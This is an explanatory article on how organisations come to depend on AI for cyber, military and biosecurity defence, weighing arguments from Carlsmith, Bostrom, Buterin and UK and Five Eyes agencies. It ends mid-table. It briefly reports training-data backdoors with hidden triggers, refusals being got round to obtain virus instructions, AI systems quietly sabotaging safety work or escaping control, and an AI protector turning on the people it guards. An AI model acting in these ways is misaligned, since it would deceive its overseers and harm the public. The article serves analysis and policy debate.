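# Dependence on AI systems for security and defence, and the risks it creates

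## What it means to depend on AI for protection

Armies, governments and companies now use AI systems to help protect people and property. These systems search software for flaws that criminals could use, watch networks for break-ins and check reports of illness for early signs of an epidemic. When a system does its job well, its owner has less and less reason to pay for the older method, and after some years may be unable to go back to it. Some people think this dependence is unavoidable because attackers have AI too, while others think it is a danger in itself.

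In June 2026, the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude that access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a foreign government can revoke it. They add that this risk lies mostly in the future, since ordinary security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

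### Reliance, dependence and fallback

A defender *relies* on an AI system when the system does a protective task that the defender could still do without it. Reliance becomes *dependence* when removing the AI would leave the defender worse protected than before adopting it. The difference lies in the *fallback*, meaning the people, tools and procedures that would do the work if the AI stopped.

Suppose a bank's security staff used to investigate alarms from its computer network themselves, and the bank then buys an AI system that investigates each one in minutes. As long as analysts still work some of the cases and somebody keeps the old detection rules up to date, the bank relies on the AI but does not depend on it. If, five years later, the analysts have left and the rules describe a network that no longer exists, the bank depends on the AI, possibly without anyone having decided that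 it should.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) describes a similar case, in which a financial firm replaces the fixed rules that monitored its payments with a machine-learning model. Shelby calls the dependency "irreducible" if the firm has scrapped the rules and has no other way to monitor payments, "degradable" if it could return to a simpler method in time, and "substitutable" if another model or supplier could take over. For Shelby, a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human staff count as a fallback only if the posts are filled, the people can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability.

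Suppose a military headquarters uses a commercial model to sort satellite and drone images for signs of a coming attack. It relies on the model if its analysts can still read the most important images themselves, or if it can switch to another model. It depends on the model if the analysts have moved to other posts and the thresholds for raising an alarm exist only in the supplier's settings. To avoid such dependence, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes that armed forces keep escalation triggers and red lines in a layer of software they control, and plan a reduced mode of working for when a model is unavailable. It accepts that some commercial dependence may be unavoidable. The issue arose in practice in 2026 with the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's model.

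Switching an AI system off does not undo dependence on it. *AI Debris* (2026), a study of what failed AI systems leave behind, lists a shortage of skilled staff, lost know-how and shaken confidence in human judgement. Removing the system does not fix these problems. Dependence also weakens control over a system that still works. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to shut the system down, yet find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

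Keeping people able to take over from an AI costs money every year, but the benefit comes only when the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) therefore treats their skill as an investment. A firm that keeps a worker active in a task the AI does better may give up some output now to preserve the skill for later. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) derives a formula for the share of the work in which people must stay engaged to hold their skill steady. The share is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the rate at which the AI fails, φ is the speed at which people learn from failures and γ is the speed at which unused skill decays. It rises towards one as the AI fails less often. With Bauer's illustrative figures, radiologists whose AI fails in 10% of cases would have to stay engaged in 92% of the work, and software developers whose AI fails in 30% of cases would have to stay engaged in 75%.

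Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calls this the reliability paradox. It rests on the assumption that people learn only from real failures. Drills and simulated attacks would weaken the effect, which is a good reason to hold them, but its direction seems right for any defence that rarely fails. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), earlier research left open how much checking capacity an organisation needs, how long that capacity lasts and how long it takes to rebuild.

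### Where AI does protective work now

AI has advanced furthest in finding software flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding such flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. Mosk found that the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, while fixing reported flaws as quickly as before.

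Repair is further behind. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found that 217 flaws had been fixed seven months into the project, while thousands had been reported. This is compatible with Mosk's finding, because Mosk studied flaws that had become public and many of the reported ones may not have. A project by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits to repair open-source software has a similar backlog. On 25 October 2026 its dashboard listed 1,995 findings, of which 1,316 still had no fix, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). The other 679 had patches, and volunteers and companies had accepted 466 of them.

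AI is already routine in intrusion detection. Woodward and Rogoyski report that firms that monitor clients' networks say AI has cut an investigation from hours to minutes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a plan, called Cyber Shield, for AI agents (systems that can use software tools as well as answer questions) to find weaknesses and defend networks in real time.

Missile warning and interception have used automation for decades. Computers track the incoming object and calculate where to meet it, and some ships' guns can fire without a person approving each shot. But much of this is conventional software, and armed forces publish little about how much these systems use newer AI. In disease surveillance, AI mostly does the first sorting. Programs scan news and health reports in many languages for unusual clusters of illness, and epidemiologists choose which ones to investigate.

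The newest use is defence against other AI systems. Developers use models to screen other models' prompts and responses and to monitor agents as they work. An *AI protector* would go much further, with standing responsibility for detecting and stopping threats, including those from other AI systems. An AI protector for society as a whole is still a proposal.

### How defences fail

Whether these uses make people safer depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. The scholar Rebecca Slayton, whose work Woodward and Rogoyski draw on, argues that this balance depends on what it costs each side to build and run a capable organisation. It can therefore favour the defender of a large bank and the attacker of a small hospital at the same time. She disputes the common assumption that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace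 because they need only one way in.

AI changes the cost of both cyberattack and defence. In a British government test, one full attempt by an AI model to attack a simulated company network cost about £65, although no public model completed the whole attack. For defenders, a Microsoft tool spent about $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel, according to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. These prices are for different tasks and can't be compared directly, but they show why both attackers and defenders expect to do much more.

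Adding an AI system to a defence also expands its *attack surface*, the places where an attacker can try to enter or influence it. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) say that AI improves anomaly detection but also gives an enemy new things to tamper with. For instance, an attacker might corrupt the model's training data so that the model works normally until a hidden trigger appears.

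A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss stops the whole system. The usual remedy is to duplicate the component, which works unless the duplicates share a weakness. *Common-cause failure* is the engineering term for several defences failing together because they share a flaw, supplier or input. For example, two hospitals may buy security products from rival companies and never learn that both products query the same frontier model. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-cause failure from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. The remedies differ, since isolating the hospitals' systems from each other would stop a cascade but would not fix a flaw that both already have.

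AI systems can also fail while they keep running. Shelby describes a model that becomes less accurate because the world has changed or the supplier has altered the model. It still returns answers on time and in the right format, so every gauge that measures whether the service is running shows no fault. This may be the worst way for a protective system to fail, because the defender has no reason to switch to the fallback.

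The usual safeguard against such errors is a person, and that person's role matters a great deal. In Sharma and Pursiainen's terms, a human *in the loop* must approve an action before the system takes it. A human *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and can interrupt or override it. With people *out of the loop*, the system works without routine human involvement, inside limits its designers set in advance, as when software rebalances an electricity grid within milliseconds. OpenAI's Daybreak tools keep people in the loop for software repair, with AI agents preparing patches that engineers review and test before merging, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). There is much less time for such review when a missile will arrive in under a minute. A person's presence also guarantees little by itself,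 since a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval becomes largely formal, as Sienicki and Sienicki put it.

### When reliance pays

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let $L_0$ be the loss a defender expects over some period with the old defences, $L_1$ the loss while the AI works, and $L_2$ the loss if the AI fails after the old defences have lapsed. If the AI fails with probability $p$, the expected loss with the AI is $(1-p)L_1 + pL_2$. Adopting it pays when this is smaller than $L_0$, which is to say when

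$$p < \frac{L_0 - L_1}{L_2 - L_1}.$$

If losses are 100 without the AI, 40 when it works and 400 when it fails, the limit on its failure rate is 60/360, or 1 in 6. An AI that fails more often than that raises expected losses, even though it cuts them by more than half when it works. The other rows of the table change one loss at a time.

| Situation | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | The AI pays if $p$ is below |
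|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old defences have lapsed | 100 | 40 | 400 | 1 in 6 |
| Defender keeps the fallback | 100 | 40 | 100 | 1 (any chance short of certainty) |
| Growing threat doubles the old defences' losses | 200 | 40 | 400 | 4 in 9 |
| Enemy waits for the failure | 100 | 40 | 1,000 | 1 in 16 |

The second row shows reliance without dependence. If the old defences are still there when the AI fails, the defender loses 100, as before, so relying on the AI never leaves it worse off. This assumes that the fallback costs nothing, starts at once, and still works despite whatever stopped the AI.

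If a growing threat makes the old defences fall behind faster than the new ones, $L_0$ rises relative to the other two losses, and so does the failure rate a defender should tolerate. The claim that defenders have no choice but to adopt AI depends on this reasoning. If the threat instead doubles all three losses, the tolerable failure rate stays at 1 in 6.

An enemy who waits for the failure raises $L_2$, because the attack then comes at the worst moment instead of a random one. The enemy may also be able to cause the failure, and then $p$ is no longer a property of the machine that engineers can measure in peacetime. Ordinary reliability figures are of little use in that case, which matters most in war.

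In the first two rows, keeping the fallback saves 300 whenever the AI fails, so the fallback is worth up to $300p$ per period. That is 15 if the AI fails one time in twenty, and 3 if it fails one time in a hundred. By Bauer's result, people need more practice to keep their skill as failures become rarer. A better AI therefore makes the fallback seem less worth having and harder to maintain, which is one reason to expect reliance to gradually become dependence without anyone choosing it.

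*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) models an organisation that decides how far to automate by weighing the savings against the cost of oversight and the expected harm. Under the paper's assumptions, the best degree of automation is lower when failures are more likely or more severe, and when human oversight is cheap.

People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about the sizes of the losses and about whether anyone can know $p$. Some argue that attackers are making the old defences obsolete, so defenders must adopt AI at least as fast as their enemies. Others would use AI but spread and limit their reliance on it by using separate systems and suppliers, granting narrow permissions and keeping people able to take over. The most sceptical would not trust an AI protector at all, because an enemy could turn such a powerful system against the people it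 guards, or the system could act against them on its own.

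## The case for defending with AI

The argument for relying on AI has five steps.

1. Dangerous AI capabilities will spread beyond the companies and states that develop them first.
2. Attackers who have these capabilities will work faster, and mount more attacks, than people can match.
3. Restrictions on AI, such as export controls and models that refuse harmful requests, will slow the spread without stopping it.
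4. Protection therefore requires AI about as capable as the attackers' AI.
5. Refusing to rely on AI is therefore a greater risk than relying on it.

Evidence can count for or against the claims about spread, speed and leaky restrictions. These claims also depend on other people building the threat, because a capability can't spread unless somebody develops it. Someone who believes that governments could halt the most dangerous work can reject the conclusion without finding fault in the reasoning. Both inferences that begin with "therefore" have gaps. An AI attack that needs a particular flaw fails once somebody has repaired it, so AI is not the only defence. And whether refusing AI is the greater risk depends on how often the AI fails and what happens when it does.

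People make this argument about threats as different as phishing emails and engineered plagues, and they would rely on AI to very different degrees.

### Can restrictions hold?

In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) argues that the main American restrictions are only partly effective. The United States bars the export of the best chips to China, but China has responded by building its own chips, data centres and models. Nouri reports that a cluster of Huawei chips outperformed Nvidia's H800 when running a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This comparison slightly favours Huawei, because the H800 was a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Nouri accepts that Huawei's individual chips are still worse than Nvidia's best.

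American regulators and campaigners also count on companies to make their models refuse harmful requests. Users can sometimes get round a refusal by disguising what they want. In Anthropic's tests, its Opus 4 model produced detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses. A company also cannot enforce refusals in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain.

Capabilities can also leak through ordinary use. In September 2026 the American signals intelligence agency NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agency CISA warned that companies based in China were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, so the copier needs access to the stronger model but not to its parameters. Toby Murray, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Melbourne, wrote in June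 2026 that open models lag only months behind the best closed ones. Pairing a weaker model with other software may close much of that gap. He concludes that defenders should assume their adversaries have AI as good as their own.

This supports the claim that restrictions only buy time, but that time may be valuable. In the months before a capability spreads, defenders who have it can find and fix flaws, as the firms in Project Glasswing set out to do. The warning about distillation also complicates the argument, because defenders use the same models that leak. A country that builds a better protective model may therefore be arming its attackers some months later. A hospital can ignore this risk because its choice doesn't affect what attackers have, but the United States can't do so as easily, since many of the leading developers are American.

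Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks fast, open progress keeps defenders safe. In early 2024 he told TIME that society should open the technology up as widely as possible, so that the "bad guys" always trail behind, "and then it's my good AI against your bad AI". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he argues that nobody gets far ahead in AI because others try to do something once they know it is possible. Other teams reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, within three months. He therefore expects that a rogue system would face many well-behaved systems of similar or greater ability.

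LeCun compares defensive AI systems to police and armies. TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could download powerful AI. LeCun answered that police keep their legal monopoly even though many Americans own powerful weapons. But police usually prevail because they outnumber an armed criminal and can arrest him afterwards, not because they have better guns. Neither advantage helps much against an attack that does all its damage at once. LeCun's claim is most convincing for threats such as spam and fraud, where defenders can fail a few times and then adapt.

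He had less to offer on biological weapons. He cited a RAND study that found the models of the time did not make such an attack easier to plan, and conceded that future systems were "a different story". The test in which Opus 4 gave its virus instructions took place about a year later.

### Defence at machine speed

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance, published a joint statement. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) wrote that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. They warned that AI was shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. They wrote that adversaries already use AI to move faster and that "Defenders must do the same."

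The agencies gave no figures to support their warning, so readers have to trust officials who know more than they publish. The warning still matters because it made adopting AI the official advice to company boards in five countries.

Murray gives the technical reason defenders can use the same tools as attackers. A model that finds flaws in a system for an attacker can also help the system's owner fix them. If the model can write a working attack, the owner can run that attack to check that a repair holds. A model that maps a network for an intruder can also show the owner which machines are exposed.

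How much speed matters depends on the task. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a notice from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists three defensive tasks: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. A bank can harden its software at its own pace before anyone attacks. But once an intruder is inside and needs only minutes to copy a database, a team that meets to discuss the alarm will be too late. The claim that people can't keep up therefore applies mostly to responding to attacks in progress and quickly patching known flaws.

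Nouri proposes a "digital immune system" that would respond in this way. A defensive model first learns a system's normal activity, then flags departures from it and acts to contain them, "before humans even know something is wrong". Banks already use such models to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri would put them in the control systems of electricity substations, where they could detect hidden code or odd voltages before equipment fails. He would also put them in the machines that make DNA to order, where they would compare each requested sequence with fragments of known pathogens and halt production if they found a toxin gene.

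Immune systems sometimes attack healthy tissue, and AI defences that act fast can make a similar mistake. As an invented example, suppose a DNA supplier gets a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and its model catches all ten but also stops one harmless order in a thousand. Staff could manage the roughly 1,000 false alarms a year, or four per working day. A detector with the same false-alarm rate that watched a billion network events a day would raise about a million false alarms daily. Nobody can review that many, so the defender must either ignore most of them or let the model act on them unsupervised. In a power grid, an unsupervised model could cut off a healthy substation.

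Nouri wants a coalition of agencies, companies and standards bodies to test defensive models rigorously before they spread widely. He also wants the models protected against tampering, because they would sit deep inside critical infrastructure. One use he hopes for is countering disinformation, where he admits that today's detection tools are not keeping up.

LeCun is more hopeful about disinformation. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that screens messages like a spam filter, so a foreign propaganda system would have to get past the assistant to reach the person. He assumes the assistant will be at least as capable as the attacker's system. Even if it is, people would never see most of what their assistants had rejected, so they could hardly judge whether the filter was working.

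### Using AI to make AI safe

Besides the threat from people who use AI to do harm, AI systems might become a threat themselves if they grow capable enough to escape human control. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI against that danger too.

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems speed up AI research, which produces more capable systems that speed up the research further. In the other, people use AI systems that are already safe to strengthen what he calls "security factors", which are the abilities to develop new systems safely, judge how dangerous they are and hold back from building them. He wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

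The argument rests on how fast safety research moves relative to capability research. If AI made capability research ten times faster while people did safety research unaided, safety researchers would have about five weeks to do what now takes them a year. Unless developers slowed down a great deal, they would soon have systems that nobody could control.

Carlsmith cares most about using AI for research on *alignment*, meaning whether an AI system pursues what its operators intend. AI systems would propose ideas, run experiments and criticise the results. Developers already do some of this on a small scale, for example by having one model read another's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Carlsmith would also use AI to make the wider world harder to attack. AI could help prove mathematically that important software is secure, or help develop cheap diagnostic tests for engineered diseases.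 It could also help rivals negotiate an agreement to slow down and check that each side keeps to it. He doesn't think any one of these uses has to be enough on its own, because many small improvements could add up.

The hard part of defending with AI is timing. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety but can't take power from humanity, given the precautions around them. If developers can hold back AI development for only a limited time, this may be the best time to do it, because AI could do useful safety work during the delay. He calls the stage beyond it a "spicy zone", where AI systems could take over and people rely on them to choose not to. He is not sure that the sweet spot exists, or that developers would stay in it long enough to benefit.

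The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, reject this plan, as Carlsmith understands them. They think AI can't safely help much with alignment until people have made radical progress on it, and that human researchers are not yet able to make that progress. They would therefore stop AI development and find ways to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith shares some of their worries, including the possibility that AI systems would quietly sabotage safety work. But he thinks a long global pause would be hard to achieve, and that it would be foolish to give up on AI's help before anyone has made a serious attempt to use it. That is a good reason to try, but people would still need some way of checking the results before trusting them.

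### When one attack is too many

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* calls for the most protection. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

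According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop every individual from committing even the crimes that almost everyone abhors. No authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And motives vary so widely that some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

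Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000 potential attackers. If each could destroy a city, a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still leave eight cities at risk.

To show what sufficient prevention might look like, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies the wearer's activity in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, the scheme would cost less than 1% of world output. Without AI it would be unworkable, because a large part of humanity would have to spend its time watching the rest.

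Bostrom does not recommend building this. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and does not say whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny. One reader, discussing an online critique of his paper called *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, complains that his critics often miss this. Bostrom points out that such a system would take years to build, while there might be only hours or days of warning. It could be built in advance and left on standby, although he admits that even this could make oppression more likely.

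Another critical essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technological development will continue. The first objection is weak if one or two such people are enough. The second is stronger, because the hypothesis explicitly depends on continued development. Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. The case for the Panopticon becomes weaker the better this works.

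His argument for surveillance also applies mainly to individuals and small groups. When the danger comes from states with reasons to strike first, he thinks stronger control at home could make matters worse. The Panopticon therefore does not support the case for using AI in military defence.

### From needing AI to depending on it

If the claims about spread and speed are right, the loss with the old defences ($L_0$) rises in the break-even model. The loss after a failure ($L_2$) should rise too, because the same attackers will still be there when the AI fails. If the threat doubles $L_0$ to 200 and $L_2$ to 800, while the loss while the AI works ($L_1$) stays at 40, the limit on the AI's failure rate moves only from 1 in 6 to 160/760, or about 1 in 5. Doubling the threat hardly changes how reliable the AI has to be, so it is a weaker reason to depend on AI than it sounds.

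The argument is much stronger if the old defences are becoming useless. In the table, $L_1$ stays at 40 and $L_2$ at 400 while $L_0$ approaches $L_2$. The last column shows the value of keeping the old defences ready, $p(L_2 - L_0)$, for an AI that fails one time in twenty.

| Loss with the old defences ($L_0$) | The AI pays if $p$ is below | Value of keeping the old defences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 6 | 15 |
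| 200 | 4 in 9 | 10 |
| 380 | 17 in 18 | 1 |

In the last row, the old defences barely work even when maintained, so the defender loses almost nothing by letting them lapse. This is the strongest case for depending on AI. If people can't match AI attacks, having them do the AI's job by hand is a poor fallback, and paying to keep them in practice is mostly a waste.

Other fallbacks can be slow. A hospital can disconnect its network and work on paper for a few days, with some harm to its patients, and it can keep old equipment off the internet. Much of the Five Eyes statement is about such measures. The agencies tell organisations to limit outside connections, replace unsupported systems, restrict who has access and rehearse for break-ins. They call for using AI, but also write that resilience "cannot depend on a single solution or technology". Murray likewise warns against deploying AI defences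 while neglecting these basics.

The other advocates do not recommend dependence either. Nouri wants defensive AI in addition to export controls and safer models. LeCun opposes dependence on closed systems from a few companies, though his main concern is control over what people read. Carlsmith notes that handing safety work to AI could reduce human understanding and control even if the AI behaves as intended.

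Proposals for defending with AI mostly leave out how organisations would maintain a fallback. Nouri's plan includes money for building defensive models and help for small utilities and schools that adopt them, but nothing to keep staff able to work without them. The Five Eyes agencies do ask organisations to train their teams and test their response plans, but those tests reveal little about the fallback if the AI tools stay switched on throughout.

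The tolerable failure rate for an AI protector of society as a whole depends on whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true. If it is, the expected loss without a protector, $L_0$, is already close to ruin and therefore near $L_2$, so almost any protector is better than none. If it is false, $L_0$ is modest, but $L_2$ might include a tyranny that nobody could remove, so the protector would have to be almost perfectly reliable. Bostrom says the case for such strong measures is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true, but nobody has a good way to estimate that probability.

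## The case for spreading defences and limiting what AI may do

A society can use AI in its defence without depending on one system or one government agency. People who argue for this accept that defenders need AI. Some would spread protection among many people and devices, so that nobody controls everyone's safety. Others would let AI act alone only where its mistakes are small and easy to repair.

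### Protection without a protector

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed speeding up defensive technologies more than offensive ones, and favouring defences that give no extra power to a central authority. He calls this approach d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, and replied to critics in *d/acc* (2025).

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four groups. Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries, which keep a house running when the grid fails. Biological defence includes air filters, tests, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. Cyber defence includes sandboxes, which confine a program so that it can't damage the rest of the computer. Information defence includes tools that help people judge what is true, such as Community Notes, which lets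 users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. Buterin thinks the same defences would help against hostile AI, since an AI trying to take over the world might hack computers, release a plague, or talk people into trusting it.

He imagines a new virus in 2042. A day after scientists identify its genetic sequence, a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it. Filters already remove much of the virus from indoor air. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak is over within two months.

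An example with invented numbers shows why this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the advice and pass on 60% fewer infections as a result, the average falls by another 36%, to 0.96. The outbreak then shrinks, although neither measure would have been enough alone. AI plays a small part in the story, as a personal assistant that recommends restaurants with clean air. The filters would keep running if it failed, so people's protection doesn't depend entirely on it.

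The 40% who ignore the advice also benefit, because the virus reaches them less often. Computer security offers less of this shared protection, because a company that never updates its software gains little when its neighbours update theirs.

Buterin favours decentralisation mainly because the centre can itself be the source of danger. He points out that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, though scientists still dispute this, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He also fears that where attacking is easy, somebody will offer to protect everyone else and then stay in power permanently. He cites the surveillance tags in Bostrom's thought experiment as an extreme example of centralised safety. He would rather build defences that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

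Spreading defences can replace a central protector only if every dangerous invention has an affordable defence that ordinary people can use. That seems plausible for airborne viruses, but after eighty years nobody has found such a defence against nuclear weapons. If one of Bostrom's black balls is more like a nuclear bomb than a virus, filters and testers will not be enough.

The criticism Buterin found most persuasive came from the AI safety community, who argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people can't build all these defences in time and must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin accepts this and suggests two measures.

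The milder one is legal liability. Users would pay for harm they do with AI, because they decide how to use it. The companies that offer or build the AI could be liable too, since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Buterin would also consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm. That would give every owner a reason to secure their machines. It would help where a data centre is careless, but a small hospital may have nobody who could do the work.

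If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all devices or none, so no government could exempt its own army. This matters to Buterin because he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI. He calls both liability and the chip controls stopgaps, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

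A pause like this would also switch off most defensive AI. An electricity company that depended on AI agents to spot intruders would lose them on the same day as every other company, while criminals could keep running small models on ordinary computers, which the scheme deliberately exempts. Governments would, in effect, be causing a common-cause failure on purpose. They could safely do this only if defenders had kept their fallbacks, so a society that depends more on AI for protection will find it harder to pause AI in an emergency.

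### Who gets the defences first

Faster progress on defensive technology does not ensure that everyone receives it. A more capable model helps both defenders and attackers more, and the *dual-use gap* is the growing distance between the benefits and the harms. These would cancel out only if they fell on the same people. A large bank has security analysts, early access to new models and the staff to act on what the models find. A volunteer who maintains free software has none of these, but faces attackers with the same new tools. Attackers can try thousands of weak targets and break into whichever they can, while each defender has to protect its own mix of old machines and poorly documented programs.

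Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI defence, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports this prediction from the agency's annual review of November 2026. AI could also give small organisations skills they could never afford to hire, which techUK, a trade association for technology companies, describes as a market opportunity.

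Buterin would narrow the gap by making protective technology open to everyone, although he admits that companies own the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines. He would pay for open alternatives through what he calls deep funding, in which jurors compare pairs of projects and judge which contributed more to some useful result. Competing AI models then extend those judgements to the many comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the models that best match the jury determine how the money is divided. This might pay for a free and excellent firewall, but somebody would still have to install it in a rural hospital and keep it running.

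Restricting the best models to selected defenders deliberately widens the gap between them and everyone else, at least for a while. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, opposes this as a long-term policy in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos model already available to members of Project Glasswing. Fable 5 passed requests about cyber security to an older, weaker model. A school's IT manager asking about a software flaw could therefore get worse help than a large company in the project.

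The Stimson Center expects restrictions to fail soon. It cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who estimates that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones, so anyone might be able to download a model like Mythos within a year. It favours putting money and attention into faster repairs and stronger systems instead. It criticises the Trump administration's priorities, citing a proposal to cut the 2027 budget of CISA, the American cyber security agency, by $700 million.

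The cut is poor evidence that restrictions crowd out repairs, because a government could pay for both, and controlling access to a model costs little. The Stimson Center also concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and the firms in Glasswing could have hoped for a head start of six to nine months at most. The Center's argument about power is stronger. Whoever decides which defenders may use the best model can use that decision to reward allies or punish critics. The Center suspects that politics influenced the American order of June 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew two models.

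### Why attackers can automate more freely

Even if every defender had the best AI, each would still have to decide what the AI may do without approval. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't give AI agents as much freedom as attackers can. He starts from software security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

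Attackers can usually tell whether an attack has worked. They can see whether a stolen password opens the account, and malware that reaches its target sends a message back to them. As Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon thinks automated tools handle such clear signals well. An agent can try something, see the result and try again thousands of times. Defenders often get no such signal. If an agent blocks a connection and no break-in follows, it may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one.

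Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect. An attacker whose attempt fails can usually move on, but a defender's faulty patch can cut off every employee who works from home, and a bad firewall rule can stop a shop from taking payments. Chismon suggests that some company directors would see little difference between such an outage and an attack, except that they can't complain to an attacker. He concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

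This applies less to work away from live systems. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC counts penetration testing, in which defenders attack their own systems, as a form of defence that they can automate. Testers can do this before an application goes into use, and they get the same clear signal as an attacker, because the test attack works before the repair and fails after it. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security says that combining a testing tool with a coding agent cut critical flaws from ten to none in four runs. Her company sells such tools, and this is the kind of task where success is easiest to measure. A test attack that now fails does not prove that the repair has left everything else working.

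Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, whom Global Security Mag also quotes, objects that attackers face limits too. An agent that scans the wrong network may expose its operator, who could go to prison, while an engineer whose AI breaks the company's remote access risks a reprimand or a lawsuit. But fear of arrest does little to restrain hackers who work for a state or live where the police leave them alone. More usefully, Krell advises organisations to approve whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, so that they don't need a meeting about each one.

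### Five tests for letting AI act

Chismon offers organisations a similar way to decide what to automate, by judging each action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these tests to two common actions. Both the wording of the questions and the answers are illustrative.

| Test | Question | Summarising threat reports | Changing a firewall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
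| Reach | How many systems does the action affect? | None directly | Possibly every machine behind the firewall |
| Impact | What could a mistake do? | An analyst overlooks a threat | Staff or customers lose a service |
| Criticality | How important are those systems? | The AI changes no live system | They may be vital, such as a hospital's records |
| Predictability | Can anyone tell beforehand what will happen? | Mostly, though the summary may contain errors | Only if somebody knows which connections the rule affects |
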